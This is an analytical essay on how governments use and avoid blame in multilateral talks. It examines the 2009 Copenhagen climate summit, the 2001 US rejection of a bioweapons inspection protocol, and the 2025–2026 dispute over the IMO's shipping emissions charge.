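In December 2009 about 115 leaders went to Copenhagen to agree on how to limit climate change after 2012. They produced a three-page accord, which the full conference declined to adopt. Three days later Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist, accused China of deliberately wrecking the talks and arranging for Western leaders to take the blame. In the blame model, a government gains when its rival is seen to refuse. Lynas instead described China refusing behind closed doors and leaving its rivals to announce the disappointing result.

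### Positions before the summit

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions only for industrialised countries, which agreed to cut theirs to an average of 5.2 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. China and India had no limits, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Governments had been holding two sets of talks, one since 2005 on further cuts under Kyoto and one since 2007 on long-term action by all countries, and both were due to finish at Copenhagen. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), the most neutral record of the conference, developing countries wanted two separate agreements at the opening, so that Kyoto would continue. Australia, speaking for a group of rich countries, wanted a single new treaty, and the European Union wanted one that covered more countries than Kyoto did.

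President Barack Obama could not promise much. The House of Representatives had passed a climate bill, but the Senate had not, and by November his administration had conceded that Congress would not finish it before the summit. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and a treaty would need 67. *The Copenhagen Challenge* (Lee and Johnston, 2010) reports that it was widely believed in Washington that even the bill would fail unless China was doing its share. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator who supported mandatory cuts, said that without outside checks on China, opponents could argue that the bill would drive jobs abroad. Obama's offer for 2020 amounted to a cut of only about 4 percent from the 1990 level.

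China and India offered to reduce their emissions intensity, the emissions released per unit of economic output. China promised a cut of 40 to 45 percent between 2005 and 2020, and India 20 to 25 percent. Such a target allows total emissions to rise. If an economy doubles in size while its intensity falls by 40 percent, it emits 20 percent more than before. According to *Premier Wen's 60 hours in Copenhagen* (Zhao and Tian, 2009), the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, told reporters on his way to the summit that China's voluntary target was non-negotiable and that China would meet it whatever the summit decided.

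In the first week, someone leaked a draft agreement prepared by the Danish hosts. *Heat's on in Copenhagen* (Groenewald, 2009) reported that the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, was livid about it. Lee and Johnston describe the draft as a replacement for the Kyoto Protocol that would have shifted part of the rich countries' burden to the larger emerging economies.

The developing countries were also divided. The small island states wanted to limit warming to 1.5 degrees and get commitments from every major emitter, including China. On 17 December Hillary Clinton, the American secretary of state, gave them another reason to press China. She said the United States would help raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020 if all major economies cut their emissions and let others verify the cuts. The foreign policy analyst John Lee, in *China fears climate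 change openness*, called the offer "a clever trap", because poorer countries would blame China if it refused and the money disappeared.

### The last two days

On Wednesday 16 December the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, took over as chair. He had held office for eight months and had almost no experience of international politics, according to an attendee's account in The New York Review of Books. That day Denmark announced that it would propose two texts of its own. Many countries objected, and a plenary meeting due at 1 pm did not open until 10 pm. The official chairing it explained that Rasmussen was "consulting on how to conduct consultations". The next morning Rasmussen agreed to work from the texts the countries had drafted themselves.

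That evening the Danish queen gave a dinner for the leaders. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Premier Wen at Copenhagen conference* (2009), another leader happened to mention to Wen that a small group would meet afterwards to discuss a new text. China was on the list of participants, but nobody had told the Chinese. Wen left for his hotel and sent the deputy foreign minister, He Yafei, to protest. Negotiators worked through the night on a draft of a few pages, which included a goal of halving global emissions by 2050.

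About 25 leaders discussed the draft on Friday afternoon, and Wen again sent He Yafei. The German magazine Der Spiegel later obtained an accidental recording of 90 minutes of this meeting. According to the magazine's reconstruction by Rapp, Schwägerl and Traufetter, the draft still had blanks for the percentages by which industrialised and emerging countries would cut their emissions. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, wanted to fill them in. He Yafei asked for more time, and an Indian negotiator accused her of prejudging the options. Merkel argued that even if rich countries stopped emitting carbon dioxide, developing countries would have to reduce their emissions to keep warming below two degrees. He Yafei replied that China could not accept the 50 percent goal. The French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, called this hypocrisy.

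Obama told He Yafei that it would be hard to make progress without some sense of mutual obligation. But he also suggested resolving the targets "outside of this multilateral setting", which the Europeans did not want. He Yafei asked for a break to consult Wen, and Rasmussen allowed forty minutes, but the meeting never resumed.

By then Wen was one floor down in a room with the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. Obama joined them shortly before 7 pm, and the five leaders settled the main terms without the Europeans. The Copenhagen Accord set a goal of keeping warming below two degrees and called for countries to submit their own targets or planned actions by the end of January. It included a pledge of about $30 billion for developing countries over three years and the goal of $100 billion a year by 2020. China accepted "international consultations and analysis" of actions it paid for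 itself, under rules that would respect its sovereignty. The accord contained no 2050 emissions target for the world or for the rich countries.

Rasmussen, the Danish prime minister, presented the accord to the full conference at 3 am on Saturday and gave delegates an hour to read it. Obama had already announced the deal to the press. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan were among those that objected to the procedure, the contents or both. The African Union and the groups representing small islands and the least developed countries supported the accord. But the governments had never agreed on a voting rule, and an attempt by Papua New Guinea to introduce a two-thirds majority had failed, so a handful of objections was enough to block adoption. At 10:35 am the conference agreed to "take note" of the accord, which meant neither approving nor rejecting it. In the discussion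 that followed, the Chinese delegate questioned the legal meaning of joining a text negotiated by a "very small group", although Wen, the Chinese premier, had been in that group the evening before.

### Accounts of the failure

Lynas was an adviser to the Maldives, a low-lying country that wanted strict limits, so he had good reason to be angry at whoever removed the targets. Physics Today's *How and why did China wreck the COP15 climate deal?* (2009) reprints the core of his article. He wrote that China's strategy was to hold up the open talks for two weeks and then shape the private deal so that Western countries would seem to have let down the poor again. He said he watched a Chinese representative insist on removing the rich countries' own target, an 80 percent cut by 2050. Lee and Johnston point out that Lynas attended some of the larger meetings but wasn't in the room for the final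 deal.

Ed Miliband, the British climate secretary, also said that China had vetoed the 2050 targets. He was defending a draft his government had worked hard for. Down To Earth's *Copenhagen According to USA*, an Indian reconstruction, says that a handful of countries led by the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, were believed to have prepared the draft.

Martin Khor, who directed the South Centre, a research organisation that belongs to developing countries, blamed the Danish hosts. The state-owned China Daily printed his article under the headline *Blame failure of Copenhagen summit on Denmark, not China* (Khor 2010). In the South Centre's *Copenhagen and After* (2013), which he wrote a week after the summit, Khor argued that almost everybody involved knew a full agreement was out of reach. He said Denmark could have asked the conference to record what it had agreed and continue for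 another year, but instead picked 26 leaders and tried to push their text through the full membership. He added that Western leaders had to bring home something they could call a success, and that Britain and the United States linked the promised money to support for the accord.

Bernarditas de Castro Muller, who negotiated for the Group of 77, also blamed the rich countries for bypassing the process. The Philippines had dropped her from its delegation before the summit, reportedly under American and European pressure, and Sudan had then added her to its own. She said delegates waited nearly five hours for Rasmussen, then banged their nameplates on the table to get permission to speak.

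Wen's account of the procedure matches theirs. He told the United Nations secretary-general that governments could not close the gaps between nearly 200 countries in two days, and proposed recording what they agreed on and leaving the rest for later. In March 2010 he still insisted that he had received no invitation to the meeting on 17 December. A missing invitation would explain his absence on Thursday night but not on Friday afternoon, when he was in the building and knew that the other leaders were meeting. China's name was on the Thursday list, which makes an administrative mistake more likely than a plan to exclude it.

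Dialogue Earth's *When China said no*, a Chinese commentary, argued that Washington was happy with a weak accord because the American Congress wasn't ready for a binding one. Lee and Johnston went further and made almost the same accusation against the United States that Lynas made against China. They wrote that China and other developing countries saw American tactics as an attempt to escape blame for the collapse of the Kyoto system by making others look obstructive.

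These accounts conflict less than their authors believed, because Copenhagen failed in more than one way.

| What the summit did not produce | Main obstacles |
|---|---|
| A binding treaty | The American Senate, the refusal of China and India to accept binding limits, and the dispute over Kyoto |
| Targets for 2050 | China, with support from India; Obama was willing to leave the targets for later |
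| Formal adoption of the accord | A few objectors, the consensus rule and anger at the way Denmark ran the talks |

Denmark's mistakes explain the last of these failures well but can't explain the first, since Khor himself said that the disagreements were too deep to settle in time. The small meeting also did not exclude all the weaker countries. Grenada, speaking for the island states, said that its prime minister had taken part and that the process was "sincere and legitimate". The account that blames Congress explains why Obama could not sign a binding treaty, but a willing Senate would not have made China accept one. Only Lynas's account deals directly with the missing 2050 targets, and it depends on what China's motive was.

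### Why object to somebody else's target?

China's objection to the global target is understandable, because a text with a number for the world and a number for the rich countries would have limited everybody else without mentioning them. Suppose that rich and developing countries each emitted 50 units in 1990. Halving the total leaves 50 units for everybody. If the rich countries cut their emissions by 80 percent, they keep 10, so the developing countries may emit 40, a fifth less than in 1990. If the developing countries' population has doubled by 2050, each person there must emit 60 percent less. Khor gave the same results, a cut of about 20 percent overall and at least 60 percent per person. China's emissions had grown greatly since 1990, so the cut from their 2009 level would have been much steeper.

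However, this doesn't fully explain why China also objected to the rich countries' 80 percent target, which set no limit for anyone else once the global target was gone. According to Lynas, Merkel asked furiously why the rich countries could not even mention their own targets, and Brazil's representative, normally an ally of China, said the Chinese position made no sense.

Lynas quoted one possible reason from an analyst with more than 15 years' experience of climate conferences, who told him that China wanted to weaken the rules now so that nobody could ask more of it in a few years. The accord still aimed to keep warming below two degrees, and Merkel had just used that limit to argue that developing countries would have to cut their emissions. If the rich countries' cut had also been fixed at 80 percent, anyone could have worked out roughly how much was left for the rest. China was also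 growing so fast that by 2050 other governments might well count it among the industrialised countries.

The target might also have been too weak. Many developing countries thought that rich countries had already used far more than their share of the atmosphere, and Khor argued that the two targets together would have given rich countries rights to much of what remained. China and India could therefore see the target as a claim on the atmosphere, even if Europeans saw it as a concession.

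China may also have wanted to protect Kyoto. Lee and Johnston argue that China removed Europe's and Japan's commitments so that nobody could present the accord as Kyoto's successor. Prospect's *Final Copenhagen wrap-up* (2009), a reply to Lynas, quotes a lawyer for an eastern European country at the talks, who thought the Chinese "simply didn't want to let go of Kyoto". China had held this position for a year, so it probably didn't invent it to embarrass Obama.

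### A plan, a fear or a muddle

Lynas wrote that China had bet, correctly, that Obama would take the blame for the accord's lack of ambition. Brookings' *Climate Change and China's Global Responsibilities* lists avoiding criticism for a failed summit as one of China's three main goals, along with preserving the Kyoto division and staying free of binding commitments. Wanting to avoid blame does not mean that China wanted the talks to fail.

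Removing the targets was also a poor way to avoid blame. Two dozen leaders and their staff heard He Yafei refuse the global target, and most of them had good reason to tell reporters. American and other delegations had been criticising China for days. The small island states wanted the targets, and China was trying hard to keep their support. According to Beijing Review (2010), Wen's longest meeting in Copenhagen was with their leaders and lasted over two hours.

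Lynas claimed that China removed the 2050 targets so that the West would be blamed, and he offered as evidence that aid agencies and environmental groups "took the bait". But Friends of the Earth International's *Copenhagen* (2009), issued on 17 December, had called the summit an abject failure, squarely blamed the developed nations and praised China the day before He Yafei refused the global target. These critics were reacting to the rich countries' weak pledges and would probably have blamed the West whatever happened to the 2050 targets. Lynas could answer that China had been blocking the open talks long before then. Even so, the critics' reaction doesn't show that China removed the targets to provoke it.

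The Chinese delegation also seems to have been too divided to carry out a simple plan. At the Friday evening meeting, China's top climate official, Xie Zhenhua, shouted and wagged his finger at Obama. Wen told the interpreter not to translate the outburst and ignored a second one. The Brookings article suggests that Wen may have been going beyond his negotiating authority, or that his officials were protecting themselves from criticism in Beijing. Their quarrel was over verification, not the 2050 targets, but it suggests that Beijing's instructions did not cover everything that came up.

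The best specialist study, Conrad's *China in Copenhagen* (2012), supports this picture. Conrad interviewed officials at the main Chinese ministries involved. He concluded that China's climate policy had changed quickly at home while its leaders hesitated to change their position abroad, and that the resulting inconsistencies kept China from following an effective strategy. His account hardly flatters the officials and fits what outsiders saw, which makes it less likely that they were passing off a plot as confusion.

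Confusion explains the conduct of the talks better than it explains China's refusals. It could account for the missing invitation, Wen's absence and the shouting. Even Obama's arrival at the final meeting may have been a misunderstanding. In several accounts he burst in uninvited, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Chaos in Copenhagen* reports that American journalists had lined up for what they thought was a scheduled meeting between him and Wen. China's objection to a global target, however, was deliberate. He Yafei stated it clearly in private, and it matched Chinese interests. Fear of later obligations is the most convincing explanation for it, and probably also for China's refusal of the rich countries' target, though no Chinese document about that refusal is public.

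The recording is valuable because the speakers did not know that outsiders would hear it. But it covers only part of about ten hours of talks, and Der Spiegel presented it as proof that China and India had prevented an agreement. Dialogue Earth's *Recording reveals dramatic Copenhagen closing* uses the same evidence to suggest that the United States also helped to wreck the deal, by using the Chinese and Indian refusal as an opportunity to move towards the non-binding approach it preferred.

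### The American trap

Clinton's offer looks more like a proposal made to be refused than anything China did. She made it in public, attached a condition China had long resisted, and let poorer countries know whom to blame if the money did not come. But the American government also wanted the condition itself, because senators were demanding it. When China offered a softer form of verification, Obama accepted it and kept the promise of money in the accord. A government that wanted a refusal would have held out for stricter terms.

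The offer worked more like Baker's threats before the Madrid conference. India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, later said that the Americans and Europeans had intended to announce a breakdown and hold the four emerging powers responsible. He said Obama kept telling the leaders of Bangladesh and the Maldives that they would get no money unless the four signed. Bangladesh's prime minister then asked Ramesh whether India would deny her country the money. Ramesh recalled that none of the four leaders wanted to be responsible for a breakdown, and that China was especially wary as the largest emitter. He was defending India's acceptance of the accord, so he had a motive to describe the pressure as overwhelming. Still, ministers rarely say openly that fear of blame affected their government's decision.

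That fear was mainly of blame from abroad. Ritter (2010) argued that almost none of the major governments expected to suffer politically at home if the summit failed. If so, the four emerging powers had a reason to accept some document, but no government had much reason to accept a demanding one. Researchers who studied press coverage of the European Union expected governments anxious not to look like blockers to reach symbolic agreements, and the accord resembles one.

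### China after the accusations

At first the accusations seem to have made China more defensive. A Chinese environmental group's review, which the Guardian obtained in February 2010, called the summit a successful conspiracy by rich countries to divide the developing ones. In March, Wen said at a press conference that he was still perplexed why people kept making an issue of China. Graham-Harrison and Lim, in *China's Wen says not to blame for Copenhagen problems*, thought his prickly tone suggested that China would remain a demanding negotiator. ECFR's *A danger or an opportunity?*, a survey of the debate inside China, found no willingness to give up growth for international commitments.

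China also tried to put the blame back on the West. In January 2010 ministers from the four emerging powers met in New Delhi, promised to submit their voluntary pledges on time, and called on the rich countries to pay the first $10 billion they had promised for that year. Brazil's representative said the four would set up their own fund for vulnerable countries.

In November 2014, after months of private talks, Obama and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, jointly announced their countries' next targets. China said its emissions would peak around 2030, a limit on total emissions of the kind it had refused to discuss five years earlier. There is little evidence that the embarrassment of Copenhagen caused this change. Conrad shows that Chinese interests at home had been changing before the summit, and urban air pollution gave the government another reason to burn less coal. The criticism may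 have had more effect on how China negotiated. China settled its position with Washington a year before the next major summit and so avoided another confrontation in front of other leaders.

### The Paris Agreement

The Copenhagen Accord ended with two blank tables where countries would enter their own chosen targets or actions. According to Harvard Kennedy School, 140 countries had indicated support for the accord within a year, and this system of voluntary pledges helped lead to the Paris Agreement of 2015. Under that agreement, every government writes its own pledge and submits a new one every five years. It must report its progress but has no legal duty to reach its target.

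This removed the issue on which the Copenhagen meeting broke down. The leaders no longer had to set each other's numbers, so no government could stop the others from announcing theirs. A weak pledge made the agreement less effective but did not prevent it. The governments still needed consensus on the text, so any one of them could have blocked it.

After Copenhagen, the chairs of these conferences became less willing to let a lone objector stop a decision. At Cancún in 2010, only Bolivia opposed the final texts, and the Mexican foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, declared them adopted anyway. In Paris in 2015, the French invited leaders to speak on the first day and then go home, so ministers could negotiate without presidents waiting there for a success. Most governments had published their pledges beforehand. On the last afternoon, the Americans found that the text said rich countries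 "shall" set economy-wide targets, where they had expected "should". A binding duty could have required the Senate's approval. An official read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections, so nobody had to concede the point in public. The French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, then gavelled the agreement through before Nicaragua could state its objections.

The link between the accord's blank tables and the Paris pledges is well supported, because governments kept using the same method. It is much less certain that they chose the method to avoid blame. The United States, China and India had all preferred national targets before anybody blamed them for Copenhagen, and a treaty without binding targets let Obama join without the Senate's approval. There is a stronger case that the French wanted to avoid blame when they decided to bring leaders in at the start, since this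 reversed the arrangement that had gone wrong in Copenhagen. But the case rests mostly on that contrast, and a chair who only wanted quieter negotiations would have done the same.

Self-chosen pledges did not end blame either. The study of European newspapers found that critics still often singled out individual states over their climate plans, but with the agreement already in force, they now accused those states of missing their commitments.

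## Two open refusals: bioweapons inspections in 2001 and shipping emissions in 2025

At Copenhagen, governments disputed who had refused what. The United States refused openly in July 2001, when it rejected an inspection system for the ban on biological weapons, and again in 2025, when it set out to defeat a charge on ships' emissions. Fear of blame did not stop it either time. Other governments also had doubts about both agreements, and each body's rules gave them a different way to hide those doubts behind the American refusal.

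### The inspection protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but did not provide for inspectors. After revelations about secret programmes in Iraq and the former Soviet Union, its members set up an Ad Hoc Group in 1994 to negotiate a protocol, an additional treaty that would help show who was complying. The group worked by consensus. In March 2001 its Hungarian chair, Tibor Tóth, put forward a 210-page compromise text, which *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) describes.

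Under the draft, governments would declare certain facilities, including biodefence programmes and laboratories that worked with listed germs. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen declared sites. A government that suspected another of cheating could ask for an investigation. None of this could prove that a country had no biological weapons, but supporters hoped it would make cheats less confident of escaping detection.

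On 25 July, the third day of the last scheduled session, the head of the American delegation, Donald Mahley, said that his government would not accept the text even with changes. In his speech, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that plants making the ingredients of chemical weapons are few and recognisable, so an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant ones, perhaps tens of thousands. He concluded that inspectors would visit a random sample of an almost random list, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating.

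Mahley also thought that visiting inspectors might learn the secrets of the US biodefence programme, the most extensive that any participant had described. They might also work out a company's market and profits from the size of its plant. He added that the Senate was unlikely to ratify the text.

These objections are in some tension, because protecting secrets weakens inspections. Mahley acknowledged that the draft already contained several protections his government had demanded. But he said officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce reliable information. If so, no rewording would have won American consent, and there was no agreement zone.

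But that judgement depended on who was in office. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) reports that the United States had blocked such negotiations in 1991 because it thought nobody could verify compliance. The Clinton administration shared the worry but decided that greater openness would still deter violations. Brazil and Australia similarly told Mahley that no treaty could be foolproof. Some Americans agreed. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), which reprints Mahley's testimony, records that James Leonard, a former ambassador, told a congressional hearing that month that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its flaws.

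### Who sheltered behind Washington

By the time Mahley spoke, about 50 governments had endorsed Tóth's text as the basis for finishing the talks. Rissanen (2001), who followed the negotiations for the Acronym Institute, a disarmament organisation, writes in *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* that this was nearly all the participants. She also reports that some diplomats suspected others of rushing to endorse the text to "score cheap points" before the American statement. The refusal surprised almost nobody. In *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*, Brugger had already noted press reports and testimony by two senior officials suggesting the United States would refuse.

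In the blame model, the government that writes an offer gains when the other side refuses it. In Geneva a neutral chair had written the text, but any government could gain by praising it. If Washington was going to refuse, the others could promise to accept the text without having to follow through.

Rissanen doesn't say which governments the diplomats had in mind, but Ward names five whose demands he thinks would have stopped the talks anyway: Russia, China, Iran, India and Pakistan. All except Russia led a campaign against Western export controls, particularly the Australia Group, an informal group of supplier countries that restricts sales of materials useful for biological weapons. The table compares what four of the five demanded with what they said in the summer of 2001.

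| Government | Its own demands | Its position in July and August 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | An end to the Australia Group, and a committee to oversee technical cooperation | Ready to discuss Tóth's text; called the American statement "totally unjustifiable" |
| India | An end to the Australia Group, and outside review when a country refuses an export | Silent on the text until 25 July, then said the remaining problems could be solved within it |
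| China | The same as India, and limits on investigating suspicious outbreaks of disease | Waited until the last day to comment, then said one country had made negotiations impossible |
| Russia | Precise definitions and permitted quantities of germs, and no use of evidence from defectors | Expressed "disappointment and anxiety" |

These governments clearly had their own objections, which they had pressed openly for years. The claim that they hid behind Washington therefore has to rest on their more accommodating tone in July. Iran fits this claim best. It had found Tóth's text hard to accept even as a basis for negotiation, but two days before the expected American refusal it said it was ready to discuss the text. In the same session it asked for the removal of all references to commercial secrets, references the Americans considered essential.

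The change of tone may have an innocent explanation. This was the final session before the deadline, when governments often make their concessions, as they did in the Kennedy Round of trade talks in 1967. India and Iran may have been preparing to give way, but the American refusal meant they never had to show whether they were.

Ward is confident that they would not have given way, and that the consensus rule would have let them hold out until the West abandoned the talks or accepted a harmful treaty. This conveniently relieves the United States of most of the blame. He also infers motives from negotiating positions, for example that Russia wanted to protect an illegal weapons programme. Australia's comments are better evidence because Australia was disagreeing with the United States when it made them. It said the talks depended on much more than the American position, and that some countries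 had never shown any urgency about the protocol.

By the second week, governments had decided not to continue without the United States. Many said in private that a protocol would be meaningless without the world's largest biotechnology industry. Some diplomats also expected China and Russia to stay out if the United States did, which would leave the protocol's supporters inspecting only one another. Those diplomats evidently did not see the endorsements as firm promises.

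### The quarrel over naming the United States

The group still had to write a report on its work. It provisionally agreed to say that its negotiating mandate remained in force, although the United States had wanted to leave the mandate out. Then Iran and Cuba insisted that the report record the American refusal. The United States opposed any mention of itself, even if that meant no report.

Chile, Mexico and Brazil suggested writing "one delegation" instead, and Iran and Cuba seemed willing to accept this. Several Western delegations would accept only Tóth's wording, that there was no consensus for continuing. Tóth finally proposed a one-paragraph report on the mandate alone. The Western governments agreed, but several developing countries thought it was not enough. The session ended in the early hours of 18 August without a report.

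In this case a dispute about blame did prevent agreement, though on a report rather than a treaty. The report could not have bound anyone, but it would have recorded that every government, including the American one, considered the mandate valid. Rissanen thinks the United States may have gained most from the report's failure, because other governments had fought to keep the country's name out of it and the quarrel had shown how divided they were.

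The missing sentence about the mandate would have been useful in December when, on the last day of the convention's review conference, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Its allies had not expected this, and the conference adjourned for a year without a final declaration. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002) wrote in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that the American position there compounded the error made in July.

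The American government paid some attention to blame. Some delegates thought it had leaked its decision to make the announcement less of a shock. According to Rissanen, it also reportedly pressed Western governments to oppose a special conference on the protocol, which would have drawn attention to its refusal. Mahley promised new proposals and said his government supported every existing arms control agreement. These efforts affected how the United States refused, but there is no sign that fear of blame made it reconsider.

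### A charge on ships' emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, agreed in 2023 that the industry should reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by about 2050. Its net-zero framework was meant to enforce that goal. It would apply to ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce 85 percent of international shipping's carbon dioxide, according to IMO (2025).

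The framework limits the emissions from each unit of energy a ship uses. In 2028 there would be an easier target, 4 percent below the reference level, and a harder one, 17 percent below it. Gabbatiss (2025), in *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*, gives the prices as $380 a tonne for emissions above the easier target and $100 a tonne for those between the two. A ship that burns ordinary fuel at the reference level and emits 1,000 tonnes would be 40 tonnes over the easier target, with another 130 tonnes between the two, so its owner would pay $28,200, or about $28 for every tonne emitted. The targets would tighten each year, and the money would go to a fund for cleaner ships and for poorer countries.

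Pacific island governments had wanted a charge of at least $150 on every tonne of emissions. The United States wanted no charge at all, and in April 2025 its delegation left the negotiations halfway through the week and urged others to follow. The IMO can decide by vote but usually seeks consensus, and its secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, had not wanted to force a vote. Saudi Arabia called one anyway, and the deal was approved by 63 to 16. China, India, Brazil and the European Union's members voted in favour. Pacific islands that thought the deal too weak were among the 25 countries that abstained.

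The American refusal had little effect at this stage because the voting rule did not require American consent. The framework could therefore lie within the agreement zone even if the United States strongly opposed it.

### The threats and the adjournment

The American government then threatened countries that supported the framework. On 12 August the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and three other cabinet members put other countries "on notice" that the administration expected help in defeating the framework and would retaliate if it passed, as E&E News' *Rubio threatens to retaliate against countries that support shipping carbon tax* reported. In October, days before the meeting to adopt the framework, the administration listed possible penalties, including visa restrictions, extra port fees, sanctions on officials and a ban on supporters' ships in American ports, according to Shipping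 Telegraph's *US to take action against ships, seafarers, flags*.

A government that preferred the framework to no framework now had to decide whether it still did if supporting it meant facing American penalties. The administration was using American power to deter agreement, whereas James Baker had used it before the Madrid conference to deter parties from staying away.

Adoption needed a two-thirds majority. On 17 October, before the committee could vote on adoption, Saudi Arabia called a vote on adjourning the meeting for a year. Offshore Energy (2025) credits Singapore with the original motion. The motion needed 54 votes. According to Lloyd's List, 57 countries voted to adjourn and 49 voted against, while 21 abstained and eight were absent.

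If the same 106 countries had voted on adoption, 36 could have defeated it, yet the opponents chose a motion that needed more votes, probably because a government could vote to adjourn without saying that it opposed the framework. Only 16 countries had voted against the framework in April, so at least 41 of the 57 that voted to adjourn had not. Some had even voted for it, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). China had openly supported adoption before the meeting, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*, but voted for the delay. A Brazilian delegate had warned that a delay would amount to rejection, S&P Global reported.

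The threats probably changed some votes. The American walkout in April had changed little, and Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*, a law firm's account, says that support weakened over the months when the administration was making threats. But nobody has shown how many governments the threats swayed. A government that had never liked the charge could vote for delay and let everyone assume that the Americans had forced it to, much as a reluctant government can let a lone blocker take the blame under consensus.

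Greece and Cyprus, which both have large shipping industries, abstained while other EU members voted against the delay. The European Commission expressed its frustration with them, according to Freight News' *Global shipping remains divided about Net-Zero Framework*. Under a consensus rule, they might have avoided this by saying nothing.

### The shipping talks in 2026

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework. A group of oil producers, including Saudi Arabia and Russia, argued that any measure should require consensus, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). They had lost the vote in April 2025, but under a consensus rule they could have blocked the framework.

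Nearly 100 delegations spoke about the framework at the spring session, which passed the dispute to a working group. "We have to rebuild trust," Dominguez said in IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reported that, in September, observers thought at least two-thirds of member states supported a central system for charging ships. That might have been enough to adopt a framework, but the discussions were private and nobody counted votes.

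The adjourned meeting was due to resume on 4 December. Four days earlier, the IMO gave that day to its regular committee instead, so there could be no vote on adoption. By then, several delegations were arguing that the treaty the framework would amend did not allow mandatory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

The committee approved an outline for a new text instead. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the new text replaces the two targets with a single target, which would later split in two on a date not yet settled. Shipowners could also invest in projects to cut emissions, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. That idea came from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Ships would have to comply from 2030 at the earliest. If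 governments approve the new text in April 2027, they could adopt it that October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*.

Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to agree on guidelines and verification afterwards (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The IMO's rules give him some support, because states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn an adopted measure by objecting in writing, so a majority of governments may not be enough. Panama and Liberia, which have two of the largest ship registers, were among the opponents in December, according to an environmental observer quoted in cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026).

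Tonga objected that the new text only postponed the main disputes until the next session. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reported that Tuvalu's minister, Simon Kofe, blamed "petrostates and oil companies" and threatened to go to the International Court of Justice. A campaigner quoted in MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) blamed "the US, Saudis and co." World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blamed a handful of countries. Although the vote had been recorded, most of the blame went to the loudest opponents, and none of these critics singled out the governments that had approved the framework in April 2025 and voted for delay six months later.

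### Consensus and voting

In 2001 the United States could block the protocol alone, so it had no need to threaten anyone. Every other government could endorse the draft without consequences, so the audience learned very little about who would have signed it. These conditions make it easiest for a government to hide its own objections behind another's refusal, especially when everyone expects that refusal.

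In 2025 the opponents needed a majority to win the adjournment. The recorded vote made it harder for reluctant governments to hide their positions, but it also showed Washington whom to punish. A secret ballot would make such threats harder to carry out, though it would free reluctant governments from blame. Which effect matters more depends on whether undecided governments fear a powerful opponent more than public criticism. In October 2025 governments that supported the framework faced specific penalties in the near term, while the blame for delaying it was vague and spread over 57 countries.

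Voting also failed to settle the matter because the supporters were reluctant to use it. The IMO did not hold the vote in December 2026, so no government had to state its position. That decision may have been sensible, given the tonnage rule, but it restored much of the protection from blame that consensus gives governments.

These cases show that blame sometimes fails to deter a refusal, but not how often, because when blame works there is no refusal to study. The United States is also unusually hard to punish, so it does not meet Siniver's condition that the target be too weak to withstand blame. Less powerful governments seem to have worried about appearances. Few were willing to vote against the framework in April 2025, and those that wanted to stop it in October had a better chance with a motion to delay.

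### Credit at home

Refusal is easier still when it wins praise at home. The August 2025 announcement, *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (2025), promises in its full title to defeat the framework, which it calls a global carbon tax. The October statement described the framework as a "European-led neocolonial export of global climate regulations", according to The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote*. Calling it a carbon tax appeals to American consumers, while calling it neocolonial may also have been meant for developing countries, whose votes the administration needed.

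Some supporters responded as the administration must have hoped. Legal Insurrection's *U.S. Threatens Retaliation against Int’l Maritime Org members* (2025), a post on a conservative blog, presented the refusal as the president's team working together for its America First goals. One friendly blog doesn't show how voters in general reacted, and most of them may never have heard of the framework. But the administration announced its refusal months before the vote, which shows that it expected credit for refusing.

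In his 2001 speech, by contrast, Mahley addressed diplomats in technical language, praised their work and expressed regret about the result. The Americans with most at stake were biodefence officials and companies with secrets to protect, and they could value the refusal without a public celebration.

Leaders probably gain the most credit for refusing an agreement when they can describe it as a bill that foreigners are sending to ordinary citizens. An emissions charge fits that description better than laboratory visits do. The survey experiments on presidential vetoes also suggest that refusing an unpopular agreement does a leader little political harm at home. Criticism from abroad may even help the government that refuses, as Obama's helped Netanyahu in 2009. Complaints from Brussels or the Pacific probably did not hurt the Trump administration among people who already saw the framework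 as a foreign tax.

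## AI summits and United Nations talks, 2023 to 2026

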